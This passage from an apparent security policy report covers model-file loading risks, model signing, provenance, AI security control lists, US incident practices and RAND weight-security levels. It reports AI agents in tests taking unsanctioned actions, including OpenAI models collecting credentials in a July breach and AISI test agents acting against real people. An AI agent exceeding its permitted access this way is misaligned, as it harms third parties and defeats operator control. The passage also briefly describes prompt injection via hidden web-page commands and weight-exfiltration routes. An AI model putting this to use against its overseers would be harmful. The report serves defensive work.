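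One flagged model, which sorts text by sentiment, had more than 655,000 downloads, and 449 GitHub repositories mentioned it. Other people had adapted it into 24 new models, only four of which had moved to safetensors. Some mentions are less worrying, since the model mentioned most often is one that Hugging Face publishes for software tests.

To examine how programs use the flagged models, the researchers then traced model names through 1,156 Python files from 817 projects to the functions that load the models. In 553 places, the program loaded a flagged model in a way that matched the reported weakness and lacked a safeguard. Of these, 533 involved pickle or similar formats. In 272 of the 533, the loading function provided no safeguard, and in the other 261 the programmer had left the safeguard out or switched it off. None of the recurring patterns in the code checked a model's hash or publisher.

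The researchers blame a mismatch of responsibility between frameworks, hubs and users. Frameworks offer protections but often make them optional. Hugging Face's Datasets library, for example, skips the integrity check on downloaded files by default because it slows downloads. Hubs display warnings on web pages, but users don't see them when a program fetches a model by name. Hugging Face advises users in its documentation to review a repository's code and specify the exact version to download, but nothing enforces this. Users mostly rely on the framework's defaults. Digregorio and colleagues had already compared the frameworks and hubs themselves and reached a similar view, concluding that most deal with the risk only partially, often by passing responsibility to the user.

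The numbers probably overstate the danger. A name in a program's code doesn't prove that anyone ran the program. The flags come from an automatic scanner, and some are likely to be wrong. For example, YOLO11, an image-recognition model, has the most adaptations of any flagged model. Three scanners had also flagged a file from the same repository, but Qin and colleagues examined it and judged it harmless.

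The count of missing safeguards is also unreliable because it includes programs that call PyTorch, the most widely used framework for building models, without setting the `weights_only` option. PyTorch has turned this option on by default since version 2.6, so these programs are exposed only on older versions, and the code alone doesn't show which version people run. The study does establish that warnings on a hub have not stopped people from building on the flagged models, and that checks by users are rare in the projects it examined.

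### Signing a model

Scanning is an attempt to judge what a file will do. Signing has the narrower purpose of verifying that the file is the one a particular publisher released. The process has five steps.

1. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file in the model. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one byte.
2. The software writes the file names and hashes into a list, the manifest. Large models consist of many files, and a single manifest ties them together, so that nobody can swap one file without it showing.
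3. The publisher signs the manifest cryptographically.
4. The software records the signature in a public log that accepts new entries but does not allow anyone to change old ones.
5. Before loading the model, the user's software checks that the signature is valid and in the log, that the signer is the expected publisher, and that the hashes of the downloaded files match the manifest.

The third step used to be the difficult part because publishers had to keep a secret key safe for years, replace it from time to time, and convince strangers that the key was theirs. *Establishing Provenance Before Coding* (2024) cites these burdens as the reason for newer signing tools, of which Sigstore is the best known.

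With Sigstore, the publisher logs in through an existing account, such as GitHub or Google. A certificate authority called Fulcio checks the login and issues a single-use certificate that links the signature to that account. A log called Rekor records the certificate and the signature, as *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) describes. The publisher has no long-lived key to lose, and anyone can search the log for unauthorized signatures. Sigstore began as a tool for software, but *Sentry* (2025) shows that the same method works for models and datasets.

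The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has published a specification for signing models. It defines a signature file that is stored beside the model and contains the signed manifest. Publishers can create this file with Sigstore or their own keys. A common format matters for a shared baseline because it lets a user's software check models from any hub in the same way.

In November 2025 the Coalition for Secure AI, whose sponsors include Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, issued voluntary guidance that divides signing into three stages. According to OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks* (2025), an organisation first signs its files so that others can detect changes. It then links signatures into a chain so that a user can trace an adapted model back to the original. Finally, it adds structured statements about the model and policies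 that depend on them, such as a rule about which models its staff may use.

### Records of how a model was made

A signature on the finished files doesn't show how they were made. A provenance record is meant to show this with a signed statement of how, where and from what inputs a file was made. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework for ordinary software, grades such records by how hard they are to fake. At build level 1, a record exists, but the developer may have written it. At level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs the record. At level 3, the service also isolates each build from the others and keeps its signing keys out of reach of the code it builds.

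These levels suit software better than models. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that SLSA and in-toto, a related system of signed records for each step of a process, can't properly represent a model's ancestry. A model may be derived from several others made by different organisations, and nobody can confirm the steps by repeating the training. SLSA can still cover the training code and the software that runs the model, and some package registries already publish provenance records for their packages.

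An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software that make up an AI system. Most depend on the honesty of whoever fills them in. Nathanson, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond*, tested one on Meta's Llama 3.3 models for a platform at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. Many questions required information that Meta had not published or that nobody outside the company could verify. The researchers concluded that a bill of materials does not by itself show whether a system is secure.

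*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the training platform, instead of the developer, documents how a model was made. Developers send their data, model and settings to the platform, which runs the training. During training, the platform records the inputs, the software environment and the results, computes a hash of each, and signs the finished list. Anyone with the platform's public key can later check that the list is genuine and that the files match it.

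This makes the record much harder to fake, but only because the platform is restrictive. Developers can't run their own code on it, since that code could tamper with the record. The prototype supports only a few approved kinds of training, for sorting data into categories or predicting numbers, so it can't be used to train a large language model. The AIBoMGen paper presents the platform as a proof of concept and suggests that special hardware could one day loosen these restrictions.

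Few organisations seem to use bills of materials so far. Vandendriessche and colleagues cite a survey in which only about half of respondents were familiar with bills of materials for ordinary software.

### Three cases that test a signature

If someone changes a model after its release, perhaps by breaking into the hub, its hashes no longer match the manifest and the user's software will not load it. Nathanson and colleagues tested this by changing a single byte in one file of a 20-billion-parameter language model, and the loader blocked the model. An intruder could also replace the manifest and sign the new one, but the signature would then carry the wrong identity.

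Signing fails to protect against an intruder who has stolen the publisher's login and can sign as the publisher. The only trace is then an unexpected entry in the public log, which helps only if the publisher monitors the log. OpenAI's models collected credentials during the July breach, which suggests that this is a realistic risk.

If a publisher closes its account on a hub and a stranger registers the same name, programs that fetch models by name will start downloading the stranger's files. The stranger can sign them properly, and every hash will match, so software that checks only whether the signature is valid will accept the model.

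Only a check on the signer's identity catches the swap, and the user has to know in advance which identity to expect. *The AGNTCY Agent Directory Service* (2025), which describes a directory for AI agents rather than models, includes this check in its verification procedure. The software compares the name in the certificate with a pattern for the expected publisher. This check can fail if the stranger takes over the login that the publisher uses to sign, for example by buying the expired domain of the publisher's old e-mail address.

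In the last case, an attacker opens an account, uploads a harmful model and signs it. Every check succeeds, because the file is exactly what its author released. The same is true if a well-known publisher unknowingly releases a harmful model. Signing can help afterwards, since the log lists what else the same identity has signed, but this is little help if the attacker used a throwaway account. Before the model is loaded, only controls that deal with its content can help. Safetensors would stop any code hidden in the weights file, but neither it nor signing would stop a model whose weights make it behave badly.

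It is hard to tell how many people these measures protect, because there seem to be no published figures for the share of models on hubs that carry a signature or the share of users who verify one. The second figure matters more, since a signature helps only if someone checks it. The best available hint is that the code patterns in the October 2026 study include no such checks. However, the study's sample consists of projects that use flagged models, so it may leave out more careful developers.

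### Safe defaults and optional checks

PyTorch's `weights_only` option opens pickle files with a restricted loader that refuses any function outside a short approved list. From version 1.13, which introduced the option, until version 2.6, users had to turn it on themselves, so it protected only those who knew about it. Version 2.6 turned it on by default, so users who updated got the protection without doing anything else.

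A restricted loader that is on by default can protect far more people than an optional check. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 people download a harmful pickle file. If 5% of them run an optional check that always works, it protects 50 people. If 15% have switched off the restricted loader, it protects the other 850, or 17 times as many.

People do switch defaults off, though, usually because something has stopped working. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and found that 15.4% contained a model that PyTorch's restricted loader would refuse. The developers of the language library flair, for example, turned the restricted loader off inside the library because its models need functions that aren't on the approved list. People who load a flair model in the normal way lose the protection without choosing to.

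Hugging Face's scanner warns of suspicious imports in one flair model with over a million downloads. Kellas and colleagues had to read the flair library's source code to establish that the model was harmless. Few users could do this, and hardly any would do it for every model.

Kellas and colleagues tried to reduce this drawback by working out from each library's code which functions its models need. Their loader blocked all 84 harmful files in their test set but still refused a fifth of the harmless ones. At that rate, many users would probably try to turn it off. Safetensors avoids the trade-off for weights because a legitimate weights file doesn't need to call functions. Loading safetensors and refusing pickle by default would therefore cause few problems for newer models, but older models that exist only as pickle files would not load.

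A flawed default can also mislead people. Keras turns on its safe mode automatically, but Digregorio and colleagues found ways around it. They surveyed people who work with models and found that names and documentation emphasising security made users more willing to trust a setting, whether or not it was secure. But a flaw in a default is easy to fix in one place. When Keras repairs its safe mode, everyone who updates gets the repair, including people who have never heard of the setting.

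## Published control lists for AI developers

Keras's developers can fix its safe mode, but they can't decide what a laboratory checks before it builds on an unfamiliar developer's model. Rules for such checks belong in a list of controls, and several existing lists can serve as starting points for a common baseline for AI platforms.

### The main documents

| Document | Publisher and date | Status | Audience | Size |
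|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53, revision 5 | NIST, 2020, with later updates | Final; compulsory for US federal systems | Federal agencies and their contractors | 20 families, over 1,000 controls and enhancements |
| Overlays of SP 800-53 for AI | NIST, concept paper August 2025 | Discussion draft of one overlay, January 2026 | Organisations that use or develop AI | Five planned use cases |
| SP 800-218A, secure development of generative AI | NIST, July 2024 | Final, voluntary | Companies that build AI models or systems, and their customers | Additions to NIST's general guide to secure software development |
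| Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) | NIST, December 2025 | Preliminary draft, voluntary | Organisations that use AI or face attackers who do | Applies the 106 outcomes in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to AI |
| Code of practice for the cyber security of AI, now European standard EN 304 223 | UK government, January 2025; the standards body ETSI, January 2026 | Voluntary | Developers, system operators and data custodians | 13 principles |
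| AI Controls Matrix (AICM) 1.1 | Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, June 2026 | Voluntary; companies can publish self-assessments | Model providers and companies that build services on models | 18 domains |
| Open Source Project Security Baseline | OpenSSF, February 2025, with later updates | Voluntary | Maintainers of open-source projects | Three maturity levels |
| AI Baseline | IBM, undated | Proposal, free to reuse | Open-source AI projects | A checklist that varies with maturity and risk |

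Only SP 800-53 has much legal force. Federal agencies must apply it, and Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* notes that contractors must too, under federal procurement rules and FedRAMP, the government's approval scheme for cloud services. A model hub or laboratory that sells nothing to the government does not have to apply it.

NIST's documents differ mainly in how specific they are. The Cybersecurity Framework lists outcomes, such as software being assessed for authenticity before use, and each organisation chooses how to reach them. The Cyber AI Profile interprets those outcomes for AI. The overlays would supply the controls. DHInsights' *NIST retrofits cybersecurity playbook for AI age* (2025) describes the overlays as the practical complement to the more strategic profile. SP 800-218A covers model development, including how to protect training data and weights.

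The overlays are the part a shared baseline needs most, and they are late. NIST planned to release a first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. The latest document on its project page is an annotated outline from January 2026, meant to prompt discussion before that draft. The outline covers predictive AI, such as systems that assess loan applications or sort CVs, and NIST (2026) intends to fold its content into two reports, NISTIR 8605 and 8605A. Predictive AI raises very different problems from those of a model hub or a laboratory that tests hacking agents. The outline does not cover the use case closest to a laboratory's work, on the practices of AI developers, which is one of four others. A separate project is writing an overlay for laboratories that expect attacks by the most capable states.

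Even finished overlays would not be a complete baseline. According to DHInsights, NIST assumes that adopters already have ordinary controls such as account management and incident response. An organisation that adopted only an AI overlay could have kept most of the weaknesses behind the July breach of Hugging Face. NIST also lets organisations use as many or as few of the overlays' suggestions as apply to them, which is too loose for a shared minimum.

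The UK's code has gone furthest towards becoming a formal standard. The government published it in January 2025. ETSI, a European standards organisation, turned it into a technical specification a few months later and then into a full European standard. It is still voluntary, but buyers can now name the standard in contracts, and assessors in different countries can work from the same text.

The Cloud Security Alliance's matrix puts more weight on audits. The Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) calls for an independent assessment at least once a year, a plan to correct any problems found, and follow-up checks that the corrections worked. This addresses conformance more directly than a list of good practices does. However, the guidelines tie the scope of each audit to the components and data the company is responsible for, which leaves room for gaps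 like the one in OpenAI's certificates.

OpenSSF wrote its baseline for volunteers as well as companies, so the requirements start low and rise as a project matures. IBM's version builds on this baseline. According to Le Hors and Leist, in *IBM's Open Source AI Security Baseline Framework*, IBM made the requirements depend on risk as well as maturity because open AI projects vary so much. A small demonstration model and a model that runs inside a bank may be equally mature, but a flaw in the bank's model would do far more harm. IBM drew the requirements from its own practices for its Granite models and is considering offering them to a body such as OpenSSF if enough people show interest.

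### One requirement across the lists

A laboratory that downloads an open model and a dataset from a hub to build a product needs to check that both files are what their publishers released. The table paraphrases how each document covers this check.

| Document | What it requires | Could an auditor test it? | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53 | SI-7: use tools that detect unauthorised changes to listed software and information. CM-14: refuse to install listed software without a recognised signature | Yes, once the organisation has listed the files | US agencies, and contractors through procurement rules |
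| Overlays for AI | No final text | Not yet | Nobody |
| SP 800-218A | Verify the integrity, provenance and security of outside models and datasets before use | Integrity yes; "security" is open to interpretation | Nobody by itself |
| Cyber AI Profile | Assess the authenticity and integrity of hardware and software before acquiring and using them | Only against a method the organisation has chosen | Nobody |
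| UK code and EN 304 223 | Developers publish hashes of the model components they share; users of released models evaluate them again | Hashes yes, even from outside | Nobody, unless a contract names it |
| AI Controls Matrix | Falls under its domains for model security, data and supply chains | Yes; it provides for yearly independent assessment | Companies that commit to it |
| OpenSSF baseline | From the second level, projects sign each release or list its hashes in a signed manifest | Yes, by inspecting the release | Projects that claim the level |
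| IBM's AI Baseline | Extends OpenSSF's requirements to AI projects | Depends on the item in the checklist | Nobody |

SP 800-218A comes closest to describing the whole task, since it covers datasets as well as models and places the check before use. It also combines three checks in one sentence. For integrity, an auditor could pick ten models at random and ask for a record showing that someone had compared each file's hash with the publisher's. For security, the laboratory might produce a clean scanner report, but scanners miss harmful files so often that two reasonable auditors could disagree on whether that was enough.

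SP 800-53 looks stricter but fits models badly. CM-14 would require a valid signature before installation, which model-signing tools make possible. However, it applies to software and firmware, and an organisation could conclude in good faith that weights are neither, because a safetensors file contains only numbers. CM-14 is also missing from all three NIST baselines. SI-7 is in the moderate and high baselines and covers information as well as software, so it can include weights. But it is designed to detect changes to something the organisation already trusts, so it would not catch a first copy that was fake. An overlay could fix these problems in a few lines by adding CM-14 and stating that it covers weights and datasets.

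The lists also differ on who should act. SP 800-218A assigns the work to the organisation that downloads the model, while OpenSSF's baseline and the hash rule in the UK code assign it to the publisher. A laboratory could therefore follow its own list in full and still have no published hash to check a model against, because the publisher follows a different list or none.

None of these requirements says what the hub, which sits between the publisher and the downloader, should do. The downloader may get the hash from the hub. If the hub calculates that hash from whatever file it currently stores, an intruder who replaces the file also changes the hash, and the downloader's check passes. A rule could require hubs to store the publisher's signed manifest unchanged, show clearly when there isn't one, and keep a public record of replaced files. An auditor could test all of this with an account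 and a few trial uploads.

No integrity check would have stopped the July breach, because nobody had altered the intruder's dataset. A baseline would also need rules for how a platform handles unaltered files from people it has no reason to trust.

### The ten practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), written with incidents like the July breach in mind. The agencies were NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect civilian networks. The document sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents. Its title refers to "super intelligence", or SI, which here means AI. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that a recent executive order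 directed agencies to use the new term. In control codes such as SI-7, SI stands for system and information integrity.

The practices follow the course of an incident. Two cover preparation, two cover detection, two cover response and one covers recovery. The last three cover reporting to affected parties, the government and the public. Some practices are technical, and others concern management. For example, the National Law Review notes that an organisation should start or resume a training run or test only when its leadership is satisfied with the risk.

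The document's definitions may last longer than its technical advice. An "SI control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break the limits its operator set, even if nobody outside is harmed. An ordinary cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its information, while a control incident originates with the AI system. The July breach was a control incident for OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face. The document defines near misses as events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one.

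An action counts as instructed if an attacker induced it, for instance by hiding commands in a web page that the agent reads. Hijacked agents are therefore not the main subject of the practices. Harmful models that people upload to hubs aren't either, because no agent has gone beyond its instructions. This boundary is reasonable for guidance on testing agents, but it means a hub can't use the document as its baseline. Hugging Face would appear in it mainly as an affected party.

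CISA said the intended audience includes organisations that work with unreleased agents whose safeguards have been reduced, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. OpenAI's July test fits that description closely. ExecutiveGov traces the practices to the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and a NIST workshop in May 2026, so they weren't simply a reaction to the summer's incidents. It also reports that members of a working group in NIST's consortium on AI commented on them.

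### The UK AI Security Institute's statement

Four days before the American practices appeared, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, published a statement on the same problem, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). It argues that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk, and that risks now appear while a model is still in development. AISI plans to work with developers on best practice that could later inform formal technical standards, not to impose requirements. The statement follows the Prime Minister's commitment on 22 September to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely.

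It is a plan for producing a list, so developers can't conform to it as they could to a finished list. AISI does have direct experience of the problem, though. It disclosed on its website that in 2026 agents in one of its cyber tests took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, and it has since changed the security of its test environment. A baseline should cover government testers as well as laboratories, because both run the same dangerous tests on the same models.

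### Where the lists overlap

Much of what the new documents recommend already appears in older guidance. The first of the ten American practices, on technical controls, contains ten measures. Eight refer to an existing outcome in the Cybersecurity Framework, one refers to NIST's general guide to incident response, and the one on giving agents clear instructions about the scope and limits of their task has no reference. These references are only a rough indication of overlap, since they show a connection and not that the older text would have been enough. Several measures apply a general outcome to something specific to AI, such as channels through which an agent could copy model weights.

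Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded to the summer's incidents by calling established fundamentals essential and warning that detecting an incident afterwards is not enough. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are leading AI laboratories, says in its *Issue Brief* that conventional practices are no less fundamental for advanced AI but are insufficient without practices tailored to it.

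The agreement among these lists is weaker evidence for their shared controls than it appears, because the lists are not independent. The European standard grew out of the UK code, and IBM's baseline out of OpenSSF's. NIST's overlays draw on SP 800-53 and SP 800-218A, and the Cloud Security Alliance recommends aligning assessments with existing ISO standards. If an early document contained a useless control, later lists could easily have repeated it. Field studies of what reduces incidents would be better evidence. One insurance study found a surprisingly weak result for the second login factor, which shows that familiar controls don't always perform as expected.

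### Model hubs and duties between platforms

The lists divide responsibility by role, and a model hub doesn't fit the roles well. The Cloud Security Alliance defines a model provider as a company that develops, trains and distributes models, but a hub distributes models that others developed and trained. The UK code's roles of developer, system operator and data custodian fit no better, although a hub that hosts datasets has something in common with a data custodian. An assessor could apply several roles to a hub, but would then have to decide which requirements were relevant, and two assessors might decide differently.

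In July 2026 the laboratory and the hub each held evidence that the other lacked. The ten American practices address this problem more fully than the other lists. According to the National Law Review, they call for notifying everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including third parties that were not the final target, such as the Modal customer in the July breach. They also call for sharing timelines and transcripts with those parties' response teams. NIST, NSA and CISA also recommend that organisations set up a channel for reports from outsiders, which would give a hub somewhere to send its findings once it had identified the laboratory.

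Most of these duties fall on the organisation that operates the agent and are owed to everyone else. The practices call for revoking credentials that an agent has accessed, but they don't specify how quickly another service should cancel a token when the laboratory can't. The National Law Review's summary includes no fixed deadline for warning another company.

NIST's draft SP 800-239, on the security of AI data centres, offers a useful model for dividing security duties. According to Mondaq, the draft treats security in a shared data centre as the joint responsibility of the operator, the tenants and the model owners, with more emphasis on the operator. These parties usually have a contract that can settle the details. Hubs, registries and laboratories often have no comparable contract with one another, so the baseline itself would have to set out a similar division.

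### One common list or several

Advocates of a single framework mainly complain that guidance is fragmented. Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* that organisations face many partial solutions and that the lack of a unified approach leaves critical weaknesses unaddressed. They compared frameworks on seven points, including supply chains and multi-agent systems, and judged that no existing framework fully covered more than one, while Cisco's own covered all seven. Cisco sells security products, chose the seven points and graded the results, so the scores deserve little weight. The frameworks it compared also mostly list threats rather than controls. The complaint about gaps is still fair, because all of the older frameworks covered supply chains only in part, and the integrity check shows the same weakness in the control lists.

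Compliance staff have a more practical reason to want one list. A company would need 28 comparisons to relate the eight documents in the first table to one another, but only eight to relate them all to one shared reference. NIST makes a similar argument for building on SP 800-53. DHInsights quotes NIST as saying that the catalogue provides "a common technical foundation" and that many organisations already have processes for implementing it. IBM also wants common norms for open AI projects, but offers its own baseline as a starting point for discussion.

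The case for several lists is that organisations differ in their risks and resources. NIST plans separate overlays for five uses, because a bank that buys a predictive model needs different controls from a company that trains language models. IBM and OpenSSF adjust their requirements to the project, because a volunteer who maintains a small tool can't do as much as a laboratory with a security department.

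Publishing several lists can also be faster than preparing one complete standard. NIST announced its overlays in August 2025 and had only an outline by January 2026. The ten practices, which cover a narrower subject, appeared three months after Hugging Face disclosed its breach. This was partly because a short voluntary document takes less work than a set of detailed controls, and because preparation for the practices had begun before the breach. But attackers won't wait for a complete standard, and separate documents let an agency publish each part when it is ready.

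These two positions are closer than they sound, because hardly anyone proposes identical requirements for every organisation. NIST combines both approaches, with one catalogue and several overlays. The practical disagreement is over how many requirements should be common to all. Auditing may be much the same everywhere, though the evidence is limited. The Cloud Security Alliance's matrix has separate guidance for model providers, but for three of its first five audit controls that guidance repeats what every provider receives. Requirements for checking a model's integrity have to vary more, because the publisher, the hub and the user each have to do something that the others can't.

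A short common list with separate duties for each role would probably work best for connected platforms. The common requirement could be that every model passed between platforms is traceable to its publisher. The publisher would then have to sign the model, the hub to preserve the signature, and the user's software to check it. Coordinated separate lists could achieve the same result, but at present each organisation can pass its own assessment even when a model can't be traced to its publisher.

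In November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, open for comment until 18 December, to give later standards a common vocabulary. A taxonomy is less ambitious than a common baseline and easier to agree on. Platforms that use different words for the same attack will struggle to compare their controls or combine their incident records.

### Adoption and results

The documents describe what organisations should do but provide very little evidence of how many do it or what happens when they do. For some, this evidence could not exist yet, because nobody can conform to an overlay that exists only as an outline, and the ten practices are too recent for anyone to have compared incidents before and after adopting them.

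IBM's announcement doesn't include the number of projects that meet its AI Baseline. It reports that an audit of the management system behind the Granite models found no major departures from ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. This is evidence, reported by IBM itself, of conformance to a different standard, and it doesn't show whether Granite models have had fewer security problems than others. As an example of adoption, Le Hors and Leist also report that IBM signs its Granite models with tools from an OpenSSF project.

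Chang and colleagues report that Cisco's research found 29% of companies considered themselves fully equipped against AI threats. This figure measures the companies' confidence, which may come from having strong controls or from not having noticed intrusions.

Lawyers expect some of these voluntary documents to gain legal weight. The National Law Review predicts that the ten practices will become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, and Mondaq points to earlier NIST publications that later became contract terms. If they are right, adoption may rise because companies fear being blamed after an incident. That fear would give companies a reason to document their compliance, but not necessarily to choose the controls that prevent the most harm.

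Compliance with some requirements would be easy to measure now. A researcher could count how many models on a hub carry a valid signature or a hash from the publisher, without asking anyone's permission, and repeat the count every few months. Checks by the people who download models are much harder to observe, because they happen inside companies. A hub could record how often users' software fetches the signature file along with the model, which would give an upper limit on how many downloads users verify with signatures.

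## Security levels for frontier laboratories

The published control lists vary their requirements with the damage a failure would cause or the maturity of a project. In 2024, RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, published a scale based on who the attacker is for frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models. Officials and journalists now use the scale's five levels as shorthand for how secure a laboratory is. A task force that works with laboratory staff has since begun turning the highest level into an overlay of SP 800-53.

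### How RAND derived the levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) considers only the theft or copying of weights. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, but anyone who obtained a finished model of that kind could run it for less than a cent per thousand words, with no restrictions or monitoring. Weights are also easier to guard than most of a laboratory's secrets, such as a model's design, which an engineer can memorize. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes, so copying them takes time and leaves traces.

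The researchers first defined five classes of attacker by the resources behind an operation. They then listed 38 ways to get the weights, from password guessing to a military takeover, grouped into nine categories. They included a method if evidence showed it had worked against a real system, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely, or if several experts vouched that it had been used in attacks that remain secret.

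Next, the researchers scored each route from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker, based on the chance that a single operation would succeed against an average technology company with basic protection. For example, an amateur might have a less than 20% chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in a model's machine-learning software, while the most capable state would have a more than 80% chance (RAND, 2024). They counted any score above 1 as feasible. They placed each countermeasure at the lowest security level whose attackers could feasibly use the route it blocks, and then adjusted the placements with the experts. Eight routes were feasible only for the two strongest classes, so laboratories that don't expect such attackers may never have considered those routes.

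The levels are cumulative. The counts in the table come from RAND's overview of each level and are approximate, because some entries combine several measures. The counts add up to about 160.

| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Examples of what it adds | New measures | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Second login factor, access logs | 26 | Not specified |
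| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, hardware security keys, outside reviews | 40 | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and malicious insiders | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard, insider-threat programme | 40 | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on output, protection of weights while chips are using them | 41 | 4 |
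| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete network isolation, mathematical verification of key hardware | 17 | 8 |

RAND says that a system at any of its first four security levels "can likely thwart" its attackers, but it says more cautiously that a system at SL5, the highest level, "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. In 2024, RAND considered that SL5 could not yet be achieved, and SecurityWeek reported that the necessary measures could take five years to deploy.

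RAND has since made parts of the scale more concrete in two 2026 reports. *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* expands SL3 into 262 controls, adapted from SP 800-53, that a laboratory could introduce within six to 12 months. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes an SL5 facility that companies could build today with proven technology. However, the facility only runs finished models, with fixed software and limited connections, so it would not suit a laboratory that changes its models every day.

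### The SL5 Standard

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project founded in March 2025, wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its advisers include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, and two people from Irregular, the contractor whose faulty test scenario affected four laboratories in 2026. The task force published a first draft of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) in March 2026. The web edition, updated in June, has 43 controls in 10 families.

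These 43 controls alone would not bring a laboratory to SL5. The draft includes only measures that take years to prepare, and leaves most ordinary high-security controls to later versions. Ten of the 43 mainly refer the reader to a separate NIST guide on supply chains.

The order follows from the task force's aim, which is to let laboratories switch on SL5 within six months of deciding to, rather than to have them adopt it now. A company can change its password rules in a week, but it can't quickly add electromagnetic shielding to a finished building. Chip makers have to include security features before they finalise a design, so a laboratory that asks afterwards must wait for a later generation. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for instance, rely on the host computer's processor for some protections, and the threat models behind commercial chips exclude physical attacks. Vetting staff also takes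 time, and a private company can't use the records available to a government. Arnold (2025) similarly argues in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* that secure data centres take years to build, while models improve within months.

The standard assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It calls for a network with no outside connections, housed in windowless, shielded rooms. Inside that network, the most valuable models sit in "Weight Enclaves", smaller networks with stricter rules. The overlay makes general NIST wording specific, as four of its controls show.

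SC-7(10) in the NIST catalogue requires an organisation to prevent data from leaving without permission and to test whether data can get out. The overlay adds a physical cap on how fast data can leave an enclave. Suppose a model's weights fill two terabytes. An intruder could copy them in under five hours at one gigabit per second, but would need about 185 days at one megabit per second. The slower connection could still carry some 20,000 words of text a second. The cap works even if nobody notices the intruder, but only if the weights are much larger than the output the laboratory needs. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet set a figure for the cap.

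CM-7(5) allows only approved software to run, and the organisation chooses what to approve. The overlay requires all code in an enclave to be tested and cryptographically signed before it runs. Researchers can't experiment interactively next to the weights, but they can elsewhere on the isolated network, where AI models may also write and run their own experiments in confined environments.

AC-3(2) requires two people to approve sensitive actions, which the organisation defines. The overlay applies this to operations on the weights and the keys that protect them. At least one of the two people must belong to the most heavily vetted of five classes of staff. Thiergart and colleagues justify the rule partly by arguing that private vetting may miss a spy, so no single employee should be able to release the weights.

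SC-29 calls for a variety of technologies so that one flaw does not defeat every control. The overlay applies this to links between buildings by requiring at least two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers. If each device had a 5% chance of a serious hidden flaw, and the flaws were independent, the chance that both had one would be 0.25%. This directly addresses the risk of identical controls failing together, but it covers only one kind of device inside one organisation.

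### Where the laboratories stand

Laboratories' own commitments don't correspond neatly to RAND's security levels. In 2024 RAND noted that Anthropic's responsible scaling policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tied stronger safeguards to more capable models but had not yet set out concrete security measures. RAND offered its levels as a way to specify those measures.

Outsiders' estimates have risen slightly since then. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) states that no company met SL3 in mid-2025. A speaker from the SL5 project guessed in an undated talk, *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight*, that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 or getting to SL3, and that some might have started on SL4. The speaker stressed that none of this was public.

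The most recent assessment appeared in December 2026, when the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said that neither was "even fully at Rand SL-3", according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). Since the levels are cumulative, a company that only partly meets SL3 is strictly at SL2. These reports give no level for Google, Meta or xAI.

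Anthropic's account is broadly consistent with this. In an August 2026 risk report, it acknowledged that its measures were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and government hackers using advanced techniques, and said that no leading developer had reached the level required. SL3 is meant to protect against insiders, so the admission is not only about threats from states. OpenAI did not state a level when it answered the Financial Times. It said that it protects its models with many layers of protection, some of which use AI, according to Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*.

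It isn't clear whether the incidents of 2026 changed either company's level. Anthropic made its admission after the summer's breaches, and the December assessment still put both companies no higher than SL3. A change might not show up on this scale, because RAND's levels measure how hard it is to steal a model, and in July OpenAI mainly failed to contain its own models.

### Objections and replies

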